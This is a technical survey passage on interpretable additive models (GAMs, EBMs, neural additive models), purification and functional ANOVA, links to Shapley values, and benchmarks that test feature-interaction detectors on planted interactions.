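A researcher can build a model whose interactions are visible from the start, rather than calculate them from a finished model. Such a model is a sum of simple terms, mostly curves for single features and surfaces for chosen pairs. Plotting all the terms shows the whole model without requiring a rule about absent features. The plots can still be hard to interpret, because different sets of terms can add up to the same function.

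### Generalized additive models

A generalized additive model, or GAM, has one term for each feature:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d),

where E[y] is the expected outcome, β₀ is a constant and each shape function fᵢ is a curve that can take any form. The link function g sets the scale on which the terms add up. Models of a quantity usually leave the outcome as it is, while classifiers usually use log-odds. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced GAMs in the 1980s.

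Adding a constant to one curve and subtracting the same constant from another does not change the predictions. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) describes the usual remedy, which is to shift each curve so it averages zero over the data.

A GAM without interactions in log-odds can still have them in probabilities, because interactions depend on the scale of the output. If a patient's log-odds of a disease are −3 and each of two risk factors adds 2, the first factor raises the probability from 5% to 27%, and adding the second raises it to 73%.

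Boosting adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. If every tree makes only one split, each tree uses only one feature, so the sum is a GAM. Enouen and Liu write in their survey that many researchers around the turn of the century were training additive models this way without realising it.

### Choosing and plotting pairs

A GA2M adds terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for chosen pairs of features. Each pair term can be plotted as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the effect. In 2013, Yin Lou and colleagues introduced a practical method for training these models. With 30 features there are 435 possible pairs, so the method has to select a few.

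The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a fast implementation of GA2M, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues presented in *InterpretML* (2019). It works as follows:

1. Fit the main effects by boosting. The algorithm takes the features in turn and adds a small tree for one feature at a time. Each tree makes only a slight correction, so the order of the features does not matter. The algorithm also averages over several resampled versions of the data.
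2. Rank the pairs with a procedure called FAST. For each pair, FAST fits a simple interaction model to the errors that remain after the main effects, and measures how much it reduces them.
3. Keep the K best pairs and fit their terms by boosting, with trees that split first on one feature and then on the other.
4. Convert the trees into lookup tables. To make a prediction, the model looks up one value for each term and adds them.

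*Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) explains in more detail how to rank and fit pairs of features. The terms in these models add up to the prediction, so they also explain it. But *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), which uses EBMs, warns that an expert may be unable to justify the model's explanations using knowledge of the field.

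FAST can also miss interactions among three features. In the earlier example x₁x₂x₃, where each feature is +1 or −1, the effects cancel for every pair, so no pair looks useful. EBM software can include three-way terms, but *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that the software's plots of the whole model leave them out.

### Neural additive models

Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues proposed the neural additive model in 2021. It replaces each curve in a GAM with a small neural network that receives only one feature. The team used a special type of unit to capture sudden jumps, but it made training unstable. Good performance then required an ensemble of about 100 networks, according to Enouen and Liu's survey. GAMI-Net added pairs of features the same year, and NODE-GAM later used decision trees with soft splits instead of ordinary networks.

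In *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, Enouen and Liu (2022) extend this approach to larger interactions. They first train an ordinary neural network on all the features, then measure the interactions in it with a version of Archipelago's test, averaged over many inputs. Finally, they train a new additive model with a small network for each selected feature, pair or larger set.

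The search avoids testing every possible set by starting with single features and working upwards. It considers a larger set only if enough of its subsets (at least half, in the experiments) had strong effects. The rule relies on the fact that a triple can interact only if all its pairs do, but it allows for some pairs being too weak to detect.

In a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals, the strongest interaction was between the hour and whether it was a working day. Rentals peaked at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days but stayed steady through the afternoon on other days. This interaction and the temperature curve together explained 84% of the variance, so two plots showed most of what the model had learned.

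Terms with more features are harder to display. In a model of Californian house prices, Enouen and Liu examined an interaction among latitude, longitude and census-block population. They needed separate maps for small and large populations in each of three regions. The model associated a large population with higher prices on the rural north coast, a different pattern from the one in Los Angeles and San Francisco.

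### The same function with different terms

Once a model has pair terms, its main effects are no longer unique. Suppose two features are each 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 only if both are 1. One way to write this function is to put everything into the pair term and set the constant and both main effects to zero:

| Pair term | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0 | 1 |

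Another way is to give the features main effects of x₁ and x₂, with a pair term of −1 whenever at least one feature is present. The outputs are the same in all four cases. For example, when both features are present, the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. But plots of the first version would show no main effects and a positive interaction, while plots of the second would show two large main effects and a negative interaction.

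Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, use an example of this kind to argue for a single standard form. Their method, purification, moves as much as possible out of the pair term and into the main effects. If all four combinations are equally common, it changes the table above as follows:

1. The rows average 0 and ½. Subtract these averages from the rows and add them to the main effect of x₁. The second row becomes −½ and ½.
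2. The columns now average −¼ and ¼. Subtract these averages from the columns and add them to the main effect of x₂.
3. The main effect of x₁ is now 0 or ½, which averages ¼. Move this average into the constant.

Each main effect is now −¼ when its feature is 0 and ¼ when it is 1, the constant is ¼, and the pair term is

| Purified pair term | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | ¼ | −¼ |
| x₁ = 1 | −¼ | ¼ |

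Every row and column of the pair term now averages zero, so nothing more can be moved into the main effects. Starting from the second version gives the same result. If the model outputs 1 when either feature is present, the purified pair term has the same values with the signs reversed. The signs therefore distinguish a model that needs both features to output 1 from a model that needs only one, even though their purified main effects are identical.

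Purification can considerably change the interpretation of trained models. In a boosted-tree model of Californian house prices, the heat map for latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean before purification, but not after. Lengerich and colleagues also modelled the scores from COMPAS, a system for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Many main effects in their boosted-tree model had the opposite sign to those in a GAM, but purification made the models agree much more closely.

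EBMs need less correction because they fit the main effects first. But when Lengerich and colleagues trained one to predict deaths in intensive care, purification still noticeably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appeared in many interactions.

The method also changes how to interpret simulations. An earlier study simulated five kinds of joint effect between two genetic variants and found that random forests learned interactions poorly. Lengerich and colleagues showed that four of the five simulations contained pure interactions of the same size, and that the main effects differed by up to a factor of three. The forests recovered an interaction more easily when its features had strong main effects.

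### Functional ANOVA and Sobol indices

The purified form is an example of functional ANOVA, which splits a function into a constant, main effects and interactions of each order:

f(x) = f∅ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

The last term involves all the features. For independent features, the split requires each term to average zero over any one of its features while the others stay fixed. Averaging f over every feature except x₁ then removes all the terms except f∅ and f₁(x₁), so the main effect of x₁ must be the average output at that value of x₁ minus the overall average. The pair terms, and then each higher order in turn, are determined the same way. The resulting terms are the pure interaction effects under the marginal rule, which is the same as the conditional rule when features are independent.

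The split is unique only for a given distribution of inputs. For the product x₁x₂ with independent features, the interaction is (x₁ − a)(x₂ − b), where a and b are the features' averages. Changing these averages moves part of the product between the main effects and the interaction, just as changing a fixed baseline does.

When features are independent, the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. A term's Sobol index is its share of that variance. In the two-feature example, the output has a variance of 3/16. The two main effects and the interaction each contribute 1/16, so each has an index of ⅓. A feature's total index is the sum of the indices of all the terms that include it, which is ⅔ for each feature here. The two totals sum to 4/3 because both include the interaction.

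Ilya Sobol developed these indices around 1990 for computer simulations, where researchers can choose the inputs independently. The inputs in collected data are rarely independent.

### Why dependent features make the split ambiguous

Suppose the model still outputs 1 only when both features are present, but the features now tend to have the same value. Both are 0 in 40% of cases, both are 1 in another 40%, and they differ in the remaining 20%. Several rules that give the same answer for independent features now give different ones. The table shows the terms each rule gives when both features are present.

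| Rule | Constant | Main effect of x₁ | Main effect of x₂ | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three, independent features | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Marginal average | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Conditional average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Purification, weighted by the data | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The terms in every row sum to the output of 1. The conditional average makes the interaction negative, as in the earlier example of two features that were always equal. Purification requires the pair term to average zero in every row and column, with common combinations weighted more heavily. It now takes several rounds because correcting the columns partly undoes the corrections to the rows.

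The variances of the terms no longer sum to the output's variance either. The output has a variance of 0.24, but the variances of the three terms sum to 0.165 after purification and 0.432 under the conditional rule. Some researchers replace each term's variance with its covariance with the output. These covariances do sum to the output's variance, but they can be negative.

In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu use the sign of the covariance to separate synergy (positive) from redundancy (negative). Their example of redundancy is a model that predicts which trees cover a piece of land. Altitude and soil type provide some of the same information, because alpine soils occur only at high altitudes. They acknowledge that the sign can mix up the two cases. In the two-feature example, the covariance under the conditional rule is −0.08, so the pair counts as redundant even though the model needs both features.

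Purification also requires an estimate of how common each combination of features is. Lengerich and colleagues compared weighting the combinations equally, by their observed frequencies, and by a mixture of the two. In the COMPAS models, the choice greatly changed the strength of the main effects. An analyst who reports purified curves should therefore state which weights produced them.

### The link between Shapley values and additive models

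Bordt and von Luxburg prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that choosing a rule for absent features is equivalent to choosing how to split a function into a sum of terms. A value function v must equal the model's output for the full set of features, and for any smaller set it must depend only on the features in that set. Each such value function determines one way to write the model as a sum of terms, which are the value function's pure interaction effects. Conversely, each way to write the model as a sum determines a value function, where v(S) is the sum of all the terms that use only features in S.

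Shapley values can then be calculated from the terms. The Shapley value of x₁ is its main effect plus half the pair term, which comes to 0.3 in each of the last three rows of the table above. Readers therefore cannot tell from these scores that the rules give different values for the interaction.

If a model has no interactions of order higher than n, n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order n all recover the same terms exactly. This theorem holds for the marginal rule, and for the conditional rule if the features are independent. For example, in a GAM without interactions, a feature's SHAP value under the marginal rule is the height of its centred curve.

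Bordt and von Luxburg checked this on a GAM trained on US census data about commuting. They plotted one feature's SHAP values against the feature's value, and the points lay almost exactly on the model's curve, even though the software only approximates SHAP values. When a model has interactions, the points scatter because two people with the same value of the plotted feature can differ in the others. Under the marginal rule, exact SHAP values scatter only if the feature takes part in an interaction.

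### InstaSHAP

*INSTASHAP* uses the correspondence to train an additive model that gives Shapley values directly. Ordinary training checks only whether the terms add up to the right prediction, so it does not determine how the model divides the prediction among them. InstaSHAP also checks the sums for smaller sets of features. For each training case, it draws a random set S and keeps only the terms whose features are all in S. Training then minimises the average of

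[v(S) − Σ φ_T(x_T)]², with one term for each kept set T,

where φ_T is the model's term for T and v(S) is the conditional average. The random sets follow the weights from the regression that defines the Shapley value. After training, one run of the additive model gives all the terms, and therefore the Shapley values of all the features.

An earlier method, FastSHAP, also trains a network to produce Shapley values, but each of its scores can depend on the whole input in any way, while each InstaSHAP term depends only on its own features. In simulations with ten features, this restriction consistently made InstaSHAP's estimates more accurate than FastSHAP's.

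Enouen and Liu also propose checking SHAP by training a GAM on the same data. If the GAM is as accurate as the original model, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy for that dataset. If it is not, interactions may be hidden in the SHAP scores, or the GAM may have been badly trained.

A failed check is more informative than a passed one, because two models can be equally accurate and still use the features differently. Even an exact match does not guarantee zero interaction scores under the conditional rule, which *INSTASHAP* uses, because correlation can give a purely additive function a nonzero interaction score. Enouen and Liu themselves prove that correlation makes the set of functions without interactions under this rule smaller than the set of GAMs.

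### Duplicated features

When features are dependent, GAMs with different curves can make the same predictions, even with no pair terms. Suppose a dataset contains the same measurement twice, as x₁ and x₂, and the correct prediction is twice that measurement. The model could be 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ or 10x₁ − 8x₂. All three give the same predictions on every row, but the curve for x₂ is flat in the first, rises in the second and falls in the third. Purification does not remove this ambiguity, because it moves effects out of pair terms, not from one main effect to another.

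The choice depends on the training method. Methods that favour few features keep one copy and drop the other, while those that favour stability split the effect equally between them. The models' predictions differ only when the copies have different values, for instance because one sensor has failed. The third model would then turn a small difference into a large error.

Real features are seldom exact copies of each other, but a weaker form of the problem, called concurvity, arises when a combination of curves for some features can nearly reproduce the curve for another. Different training methods can then produce noticeably different plots from the same data. Enouen and Liu's survey reports that these differences can even change whether a sensitive attribute appears to raise or lower a prediction. They quote Rich Caruana, one of the developers of GA2M, who had expected interactions to be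 the hard part of his research on additive models but concluded that correlations "are from the devil".

One remedy is to penalise models whose curves are strongly correlated. Another is to collect many sparse models that predict almost equally well and compare their curves, although this gives people much more to read. InstaSHAP's training would divide the effect evenly between two exact copies of a feature, but this split is a convention, because the data contain no evidence about which copy matters.

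A model's curves can also mislead when the outcome depends on something outside the dataset. In Enouen and Liu's model of hospital deaths, risk fell as patients became more alert, but rose again between 13 and 15, the top score on a standard scale of consciousness. They think this is probably because patients who score below 15 receive special care. The curve correctly shows how the model predicts, but a doctor who read it as the effect of alertness would draw the wrong conclusion. The plot does make the strange pattern easy to notice.

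### Explanations with a guarantee

Someone who must justify a single decision may want to know which features were enough to guarantee it. A set of features is a sufficient explanation if, as long as those features keep their values, no allowed change to the others can alter the predicted class. The full set is always sufficient, so the aim is to find the smallest sufficient set.

Finding a sufficient explanation is relatively easy for a neural additive model without interactions. Each feature, if free to vary, can lower the winning score by at most a fixed amount. Suppose the score is 3 above the threshold and the maximum drops for three features are 1, 2 and 4. The first two features can vary together without changing the class, so the third is a sufficient explanation by itself. Finding the drops requires a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output, but the number of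 runs grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, prove that interactions remove this advantage. Even if each term contains at most a constant number of features, finding the smallest sufficient explanation is Σ₂ᴾ-hard. The class Σ₂ᴾ contains yes-or-no problems about whether some choice works against every possible reply, where checking one choice against one reply is quick. Here the choice is a small set of features to fix, and the replies are the possible values of the other features. A fast algorithm for any Σ₂ᴾ-hard problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class, which most computer scientists consider impossible. In the worst case, the verifier would have to run an exponential number of times.

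The proof starts from a known hard problem about logical formulas of the form "A and B, or C and D, or …", with a limited number of conditions in each part. Refaeli and colleagues build an additive model with one term per part. Each term outputs 1 if all the conditions in its part hold and 0 otherwise. They subtract ½ from the sum, so the model's score is positive exactly when the formula is true. Finding a smallest sufficient explanation of the model would then also solve the hard problem.

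The theorem does not say how large the constant has to be, so it does not show that models with only pairs are hard. It also concerns the worst case. Refaeli and colleagues give efficient algorithms, in the sense that the number of rounds of verification grows linearly, under either of two restrictions:

- **Strong sufficiency.** The explanation must hold even if each term can use its own values for the features that vary. This allows the algorithm to analyse each term separately.
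- **A sparse interaction graph.** Draw a link between any two features that appear in the same term. Each connected group of features must be small.

Strong sufficiency can reject explanations that are sufficient in the ordinary sense. In one of their examples, x₁ and x₃ are fixed and x₂ can be 0 or 1. One term contributes −2 if x₂ is 0 and 3 if it is 1, while another contributes 3 if x₂ is 0 and −2 if it is 1. The total is 1 either way, so x₁ and x₃ are sufficient. But strong sufficiency allows the terms to use different values of x₂. If the first uses 0 and the second uses 1, the total is −4 and the explanation fails. Every strongly sufficient explanation is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, though it may include more features than necessary.

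A sparse interaction graph avoids this loss and gives the smallest ordinary explanation. But limiting a model to pairwise interactions does not make its graph sparse. If x₁ interacts with x₂, x₂ with x₃, and so on, the chain joins all the features into one group.

Refaeli and colleagues tested both algorithms on nine tabular datasets, using models with feature pairs and allowing only small changes to the inputs. They compared the algorithms with two methods that start from all the features and remove one at a time for as long as the guarantee holds. With sparse graphs, the new explanations were smaller on average on every dataset. On a home-equity loan dataset, they used 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for the other methods. The new algorithm was the fastest on seven datasets. With strong sufficiency, the new algorithm was the fastest on eight datasets, but its explanations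 were the smallest on only four.

The guarantees apply to additive models, and current verifiers cannot handle the largest neural networks. For an ordinary network of moderate size, Refaeli and colleagues suggest detecting its main interactions, training a sparse additive model that includes them, and explaining that model instead. The guarantees then cover the additive model's predictions, which may differ from the original network's.

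## Tests with interactions planted in advance

Before replacing a network with a sparse additive model, an analyst has to find the network's main interactions. The true interactions in real data are unknown, so researchers test detection methods on artificial data. They generate the data from a formula with known interactions and count how many a method recovers.

### Comparing models with and without an interaction

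Additive Groves, the method that Sorokina and colleagues proposed in 2008, tests a pair of features by training two models on the same data. One model may use any interaction, while the other may not use an interaction between the two features. If the features interact, the restricted model should predict new cases less accurately. The strength of the interaction is

I = (error of the restricted model − error of the unrestricted model) / standard deviation of the outcome.

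(The paper prints the subtraction in the reverse order, which would make real interactions negative.) To allow for chance, Sorokina and colleagues train the unrestricted model ten times with different random seeds. They report an interaction only if I is more than three times the standard deviation of that model's error, measured on the same scale.

It is hard to forbid one interaction without harming the rest of the model. Two features can interact in a decision tree only if they appear on the same path, so the obvious restriction is to allow only one of them on each path. But if A and B both matter and do not interact, a tree that splits on A at the root still loses accuracy because it can never split on B. Averaging many such trees does not help, because most of them would split on the more important feature first.

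Additive Groves adds up the predictions of several trees, each trained on the errors that the others leave. No single tree may use both A and B, but one tree can use A and another can use B. Whenever the algorithm trains a tree, it builds one version without A and one without B, and keeps the more accurate one. For a set of k features, it builds k versions, each leaving out a different feature, which follows the formal definition of an interaction.

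Sorokina and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 training cases from the formula

f = π^(x₁x₂) √(2x₃) − sin⁻¹(x₄) + log(x₃ + x₅) − (x₉/x₁₀) √(x₇/x₈) − x₂x₇.

The formula has 11 interacting pairs among ten features, and x₆ has no effect. Before testing any pairs, the team discarded features that the model could lose without much harm, which removed x₆ and x₈. Of the 28 pairs that remained, eight interact. The method found six of them and reported no false positives. It missed {x₃, x₅} and {x₇, x₁₀}, probably because x₅ and x₁₀ vary only between 0.6 and 1 and so have little influence. Discarding x₈ had already eliminated the other three interacting pairs, so the method found six of the 11 planted pairs in total.

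Discarding features first is necessary because features can be correlated. If x₃ is nearly a copy of x₂, a model that is not allowed to combine x₁ with x₂ can combine x₁ with x₃ instead. Its accuracy does not fall, so the test misses the interaction.

Formulas without interactions can also show whether a test gives false positives. For x₁² + x₂², a test based on partial dependence, the idea behind the H-statistic, wrongly found an interaction in three of five datasets. Additive Groves found none. Its main drawback is that it is slow, because it needs a separate restricted model for every candidate set of features.

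### Tracing weights through a network

Neural Interaction Detection avoids this repeated training by reading interactions from the weights of one trained network. Tsang and colleagues released it in 2017 and presented it at a conference in 2018. The method relies on the network's final output being a weighted sum of its last hidden units. A sum creates no interactions, so two features can interact only if connections lead from both of them to a shared hidden unit.

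The method works as follows:

1. Train a network with a penalty on large weights, so that unnecessary connections shrink towards zero.
2. At each unit in the first hidden layer, look up the weights from the features in a candidate set, ignore their signs and take the smallest. If any feature in the set has no connection to the unit, this number is zero.
3. Multiply it by the unit's influence on the output. To find the influence, multiply the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output, then add up the paths.
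4. Add the results for all the units in the first layer.

Suppose a unit has weights of 3, 2 and 0.1 on x₁, x₂ and x₃, and an influence of 0.5. The unit adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the score of {x₁, x₂}, but only 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to the score of {x₁, x₃}.

To search for larger sets, the method sorts the features by weight at each unit and considers only the top two, the top three and so on. With ten features, this gives nine candidates per unit instead of 1,013. The method then adds the highest-ranked sets to an additive model one at a time until the model's predictions stop improving.

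Weights can indicate an interaction where none exists. The expression max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂) equals x₁ + x₂, which is additive. But both of its units combine the two features, so the method gives the pair a score of 2. Tsang and colleagues consider it very unlikely that interactions would cancel exactly like this in a trained network.

The opposite error occurs when the network first combines features in a later layer. In max(0, max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) − 1), each first-layer unit receives only one feature, so the pair scores zero even though the two features interact. *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks* (2022) lists this reliance on the first layer among the method's limitations. It adds that the scores are hard to compare between networks and come with no test of statistical significance.

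### Ten test functions

Tsang and colleagues compared the method with four older ones on ten functions of ten features each, using 30,000 cases per function. The first function was the formula from the Additive Groves test. The others mixed interactions between pairs of features with interactions among larger sets, using terms such as x₈x₉x₁₀ and 1/(1 + x₁² + x₂² + x₃²).

The measure of accuracy was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen interacting pair ranks above a randomly chosen non-interacting pair. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

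| Method | Average of ten functions | Function 5 | Function 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way analysis of variance | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Hierarchical lasso | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| RuleFit (partial dependence) | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Additive Groves | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Neural Interaction Detection, plain network | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Neural Interaction Detection, with side networks | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

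The analysis of variance and the lasso, a regression that shrinks unneeded terms to zero, used quadratic models, which fit many of these functions poorly. Additive Groves did about as well as the new method on most functions. When the network has side networks, Function 5 accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the two methods' averages.

Each side network receives one feature and is meant to absorb its main effect, so that the main network does not represent it as a false interaction. The side networks raised the AUC from 0.85 to almost 1 on function 4. They made the results worse on function 6, because the term √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²) looks much like a sum of three separate parabolas. The side networks learned the parabolas, and the interaction largely disappeared from the main network.

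The comparison is also slightly biased toward the new method, because Tsang and colleagues tried six ways of averaging the weights in step 2 and chose the minimum because it worked best on these same ten functions. They also give a separate argument for using the minimum. If a quadratic function approximates a single unit that receives two features, the size of its product term is close to a constant multiple of the smaller weight.

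A ranking with a high AUC can also contain many errors when interactions are rare. In another test with 1,000 features, 950 of the 499,500 pairs interacted and the AUC was 0.984. On average, an interacting pair therefore ranked below 1.6% of the pairs that did not interact, or about 8,000 pairs. A few very weak interactions near the bottom of the ranking could account for much of this, but an analyst could not assume that the top 950 pairs were all real interactions.

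The search for larger sets of features made another kind of error. For x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, which has only pairwise interactions, it often reported a single interaction among all three features.

*Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) still uses the ten functions to test LENS, a method that returns a list of pairs instead of a ranking. LENS uses separate parts of the data to propose, confirm and evaluate pairs. The paper also uses newly generated datasets of 20,000 rows with 10, 30 or 50 features, which give between 45 and 1,225 candidate pairs. Some of these datasets contain no interactions, so any pair a method lists is a false discovery. AUC cannot measure this error because it requires at least one interacting pair.

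### Archipelago's two contexts

Tsang and colleagues checked Archipelago's pair test on four functions of 40 features. The test runs once with all the other features present and once with none of them. Each feature equals 1 when present and −1 when absent. The first function adds up single features and products of two features. The other three contain terms that equal 1 if every feature in a set has a required value and −1 otherwise. For example, one term requires features 1 to 20 all to be present.

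Archipelago had an AUC of 1 on all four functions. On the first, Neural Interaction Detection reached 0.94 and the other methods reached 1. On the other three, the analysis of variance, Neural Interaction Detection, the Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor scored between 0.48 and 0.56, about the same as random ranking.

Much of this difference comes from sampling. If 20 features are present or absent at random, all 20 are present in about one in a million inputs, so the random inputs a method learns from will almost never include one that changes the term. The exact Shapley interaction index ranks the pairs perfectly in the function with two terms that each require 20 features to be present. It gives every interacting pair at least 2/19 and every other pair zero. But calculating it exactly for 40 features takes about a trillion model runs, so the score of 0.50 must come from approximating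 the index.

Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose interactions suited to Archipelago's two contexts. The hardest mixed term in their test had only three features, and the two contexts are enough to reveal every pair in it. The same contexts would not be enough for a slightly larger term that requires x₁ and x₂ to be present and x₃ and x₄ to be absent. Archipelago would find {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄} but miss the other four pairs. To detect the interaction between x₁ and x₃, for example, a test must keep x₂ present and x₄ absent, which neither context does.

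The team also looked for signs of such mixed interactions in BERT, a language model, and ResNet152, an image classifier. Once the test included the two standard contexts, adding random contexts changed the list of strongest pairs relatively little. This suggests that the list is stable, but nobody knows the true interactions in these models, so it could still be wrong.

### Models trained on artificial languages

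Jumelet and Zuidema planted interactions in a grammar instead of a formula. They trained small networks to tell valid strings of symbols from strings with one error until the networks made no mistakes on the training or test data. A network that always gives the right answer has probably learned the rules of the grammar, so a good method should recover those rules from it. The published results are for LSTMs with 20 hidden units, and transformers gave similar results.

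In the simpler language, a string is valid if its first two symbols are the same. The remaining symbols are random, so the only interaction is between the first two. The study ranked each symbol's interactions with the others and scored the position of the correct partner, from 0 for last place to 1 for first. A random ranking scores about 0.5 on average.

The baseline affected the scores more than the method did. When zeros replaced the absent symbols, the Shapley interaction index scored 0.70, Shapley-Taylor 0.83, Integrated Hessians 0.81 and Archipelago 0.30. When baselines came from other valid strings, the first three methods scored 1.00 and Archipelago 0.24. When they came from invalid strings, Archipelago rose to 1.00 and Integrated Hessians fell to 0.31, while the two Shapley indices stayed at 1.00.

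The harder language consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, such as ([])(). Each bracket should interact most strongly with its partner. The comparison included group ablation, which measures how much the output falls when both members of a pair are absent.

| Method | Zeros | Other bracket type | Marginal average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
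| Shapley interaction index | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.59 | 0.84 | – | – |
| Archipelago | 0.47 | 0.53 | – | – |

The best baseline replaced each absent bracket with the same bracket of the other type, so that ( became [ and ) became ]. This suits the task unusually well because changing one bracket of a pair makes the string invalid unless the other changes too. Jumelet and Zuidema point out that ordinary language has no obvious equivalent. The conditional average scored nearly as well without a special rule, but it requires realistic replacements for the missing symbols, which are easy to find in a small artificial language and much harder to find in English.

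The paper concludes that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians "consistently fail" to recover the correct interactions. This is true of the brackets, but both methods scored 1.00 on the simpler language with a suitable baseline. In the bracket test, a string is valid only if every pair matches, so changing one bracket matters only when the rest of the string is correct. Brackets that are not partners therefore also interact under the formal definition. The test measures whether a method ranks partners highest, rather than whether it separates pairs that interact from pairs that do not.

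Baselines that worked well on brackets did not always work well on English. Jumelet and Zuidema next examined RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, after training it further to judge whether sentences are grammatical. They checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on in a standard grammatical analysis, as an adjective depends on its noun. Zeros, the worst baseline for most methods on brackets, gave some of the best scores on English, with 0.75 for the Shapley interaction index and 0.74 for Shapley-Taylor. Group ablation scored 0.76 when a padding symbol replaced the absent words, but only 0.49 with the marginal average, which had worked well on brackets.

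These scores are harder to interpret because the correct answer is uncertain. RoBERTa may judge sentences without using the relations grammarians identify, in which case a faithful method should score poorly. The two researchers leave open the wider question of whether results from small artificial tasks hold for large models, which they call the "Attribution Generalisation problem".

### Two new methods from 2026

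Often only the developers of a new interaction score have tested it. Massi (2026), in *IMEX*, introduces one score for single features and another for interactions, but tests only the score for single features. The tests use three artificial datasets of 2,000 to 6,000 rows each, describing shop purchases, online purchases and petrol stations. They compare the score with INVASE, a neural network that selects the relevant features for each case.

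On one task, predicting how much a household spends on promotions, three features were relevant. INVASE's F1 score, which reflects both missed features and false alarms, was perfect for total spending and zero for the other two. IMEX scored between 0.46 and 0.47 for all three, so it identified more of the relevant features but missed them in many cases. For a feature that is never relevant, the F1 score is zero whether or not a method raises false alarms, so the published tables do not show how often either method raised them.

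A simple planted test would have shown that the interaction score can be nonzero for an additive function, which has no interactions. The score ignores the signs of the output changes, comparing the size of the change from removing both features with the sum of the sizes of the changes from removing each one alone. For x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1), with absent features set to 0, removing either feature changes the output by 1, while removing both changes it by 0. The raw interaction score is therefore |0 − (1 + 1)| = 2.

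*Beyond feature attribution* (Oh, 2026) tests whether localized CBFI detects interactions planted in the data. The method replaces features with random values from the dataset and separates each feature's main effect from its interactions. Oh trained random forests on data from five kinds of formula, including a plain sum, a product of three features and XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two conditions holds. The reported interaction scores were near zero for the sum and large for the product and XOR.

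A further test used the formula x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄ plus noise. Oh divided each method's score for the interacting features by its score for the additive ones. The ratio was 1,952.7 for localized CBFI, 41.9 for SHAP interaction values and 13.9 for the H-statistic, so all three methods clearly separated the two kinds of feature. The largest ratio is imprecise because it comes from dividing two rounded scores, 1.1716 and 0.0006. The unrounded scores could give a ratio anywhere from about 1,800 to 2,130.

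The printed formulas do not match the reported results. They define a main effect as the average fall in output when one feature takes random values, and an interaction as the fall when both do, minus the two main effects. For XOR with two independent features that are equally likely to be 0 or 1, randomising either feature moves the average output to ½. Each main effect should therefore be ½ in size, but Oh reports less than 0.01. The sign is also a problem. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with zeros as the replacement values, both main effects are 1 and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Under Oh's rules, a negative score means suppression, even though these two features have an effect only together. The experiments may have used formulas other than the printed ones, so another team should repeat the experiments before anyone relies on the ratios.

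### From planted interactions to real ones

If a method has direct access to a function and misses an interaction in it, the method or its approximation is at fault. Most tests instead explain a model trained on data from the function, and the model may have learned something else. For example, the side networks turned √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²) into three parabolas. An accurate explanation of that network would show little interaction among the three features, and the benchmark would count this as an error.

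In the paper that gives features labels such as "redundant" and "reversed", Oh runs every artificial test twice, applying the explanation method first to the true function and then to a model fitted to data from that function. Errors in the first run come from the explanation method alone, while errors in the second can also come from the model, which may have missed a planted interaction or learned one that isn't in the true function.

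The perfect accuracy of Jumelet and Zuidema's network is another safeguard, but only for strings like those in the training and test data. Replacing symbols with zeros produces inputs that the network was never trained on, and its behaviour on them may have nothing to do with the grammar. A low score with a zero baseline therefore does not necessarily mean that the interaction method is flawed.

Data with planted interactions also tend to be tidier than real data. Many of the tests above use independent features, but correlation can hide interactions or create false ones. Heiß and colleagues included correlated features in their tests of SAILS, which models how the slope of one feature's effect changes with the others. SAILS correctly detected no interaction for a feature that had no effect on the outcome but was strongly correlated with the feature under study. Adding higher-order interactions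 slightly increased the number of false alarms.

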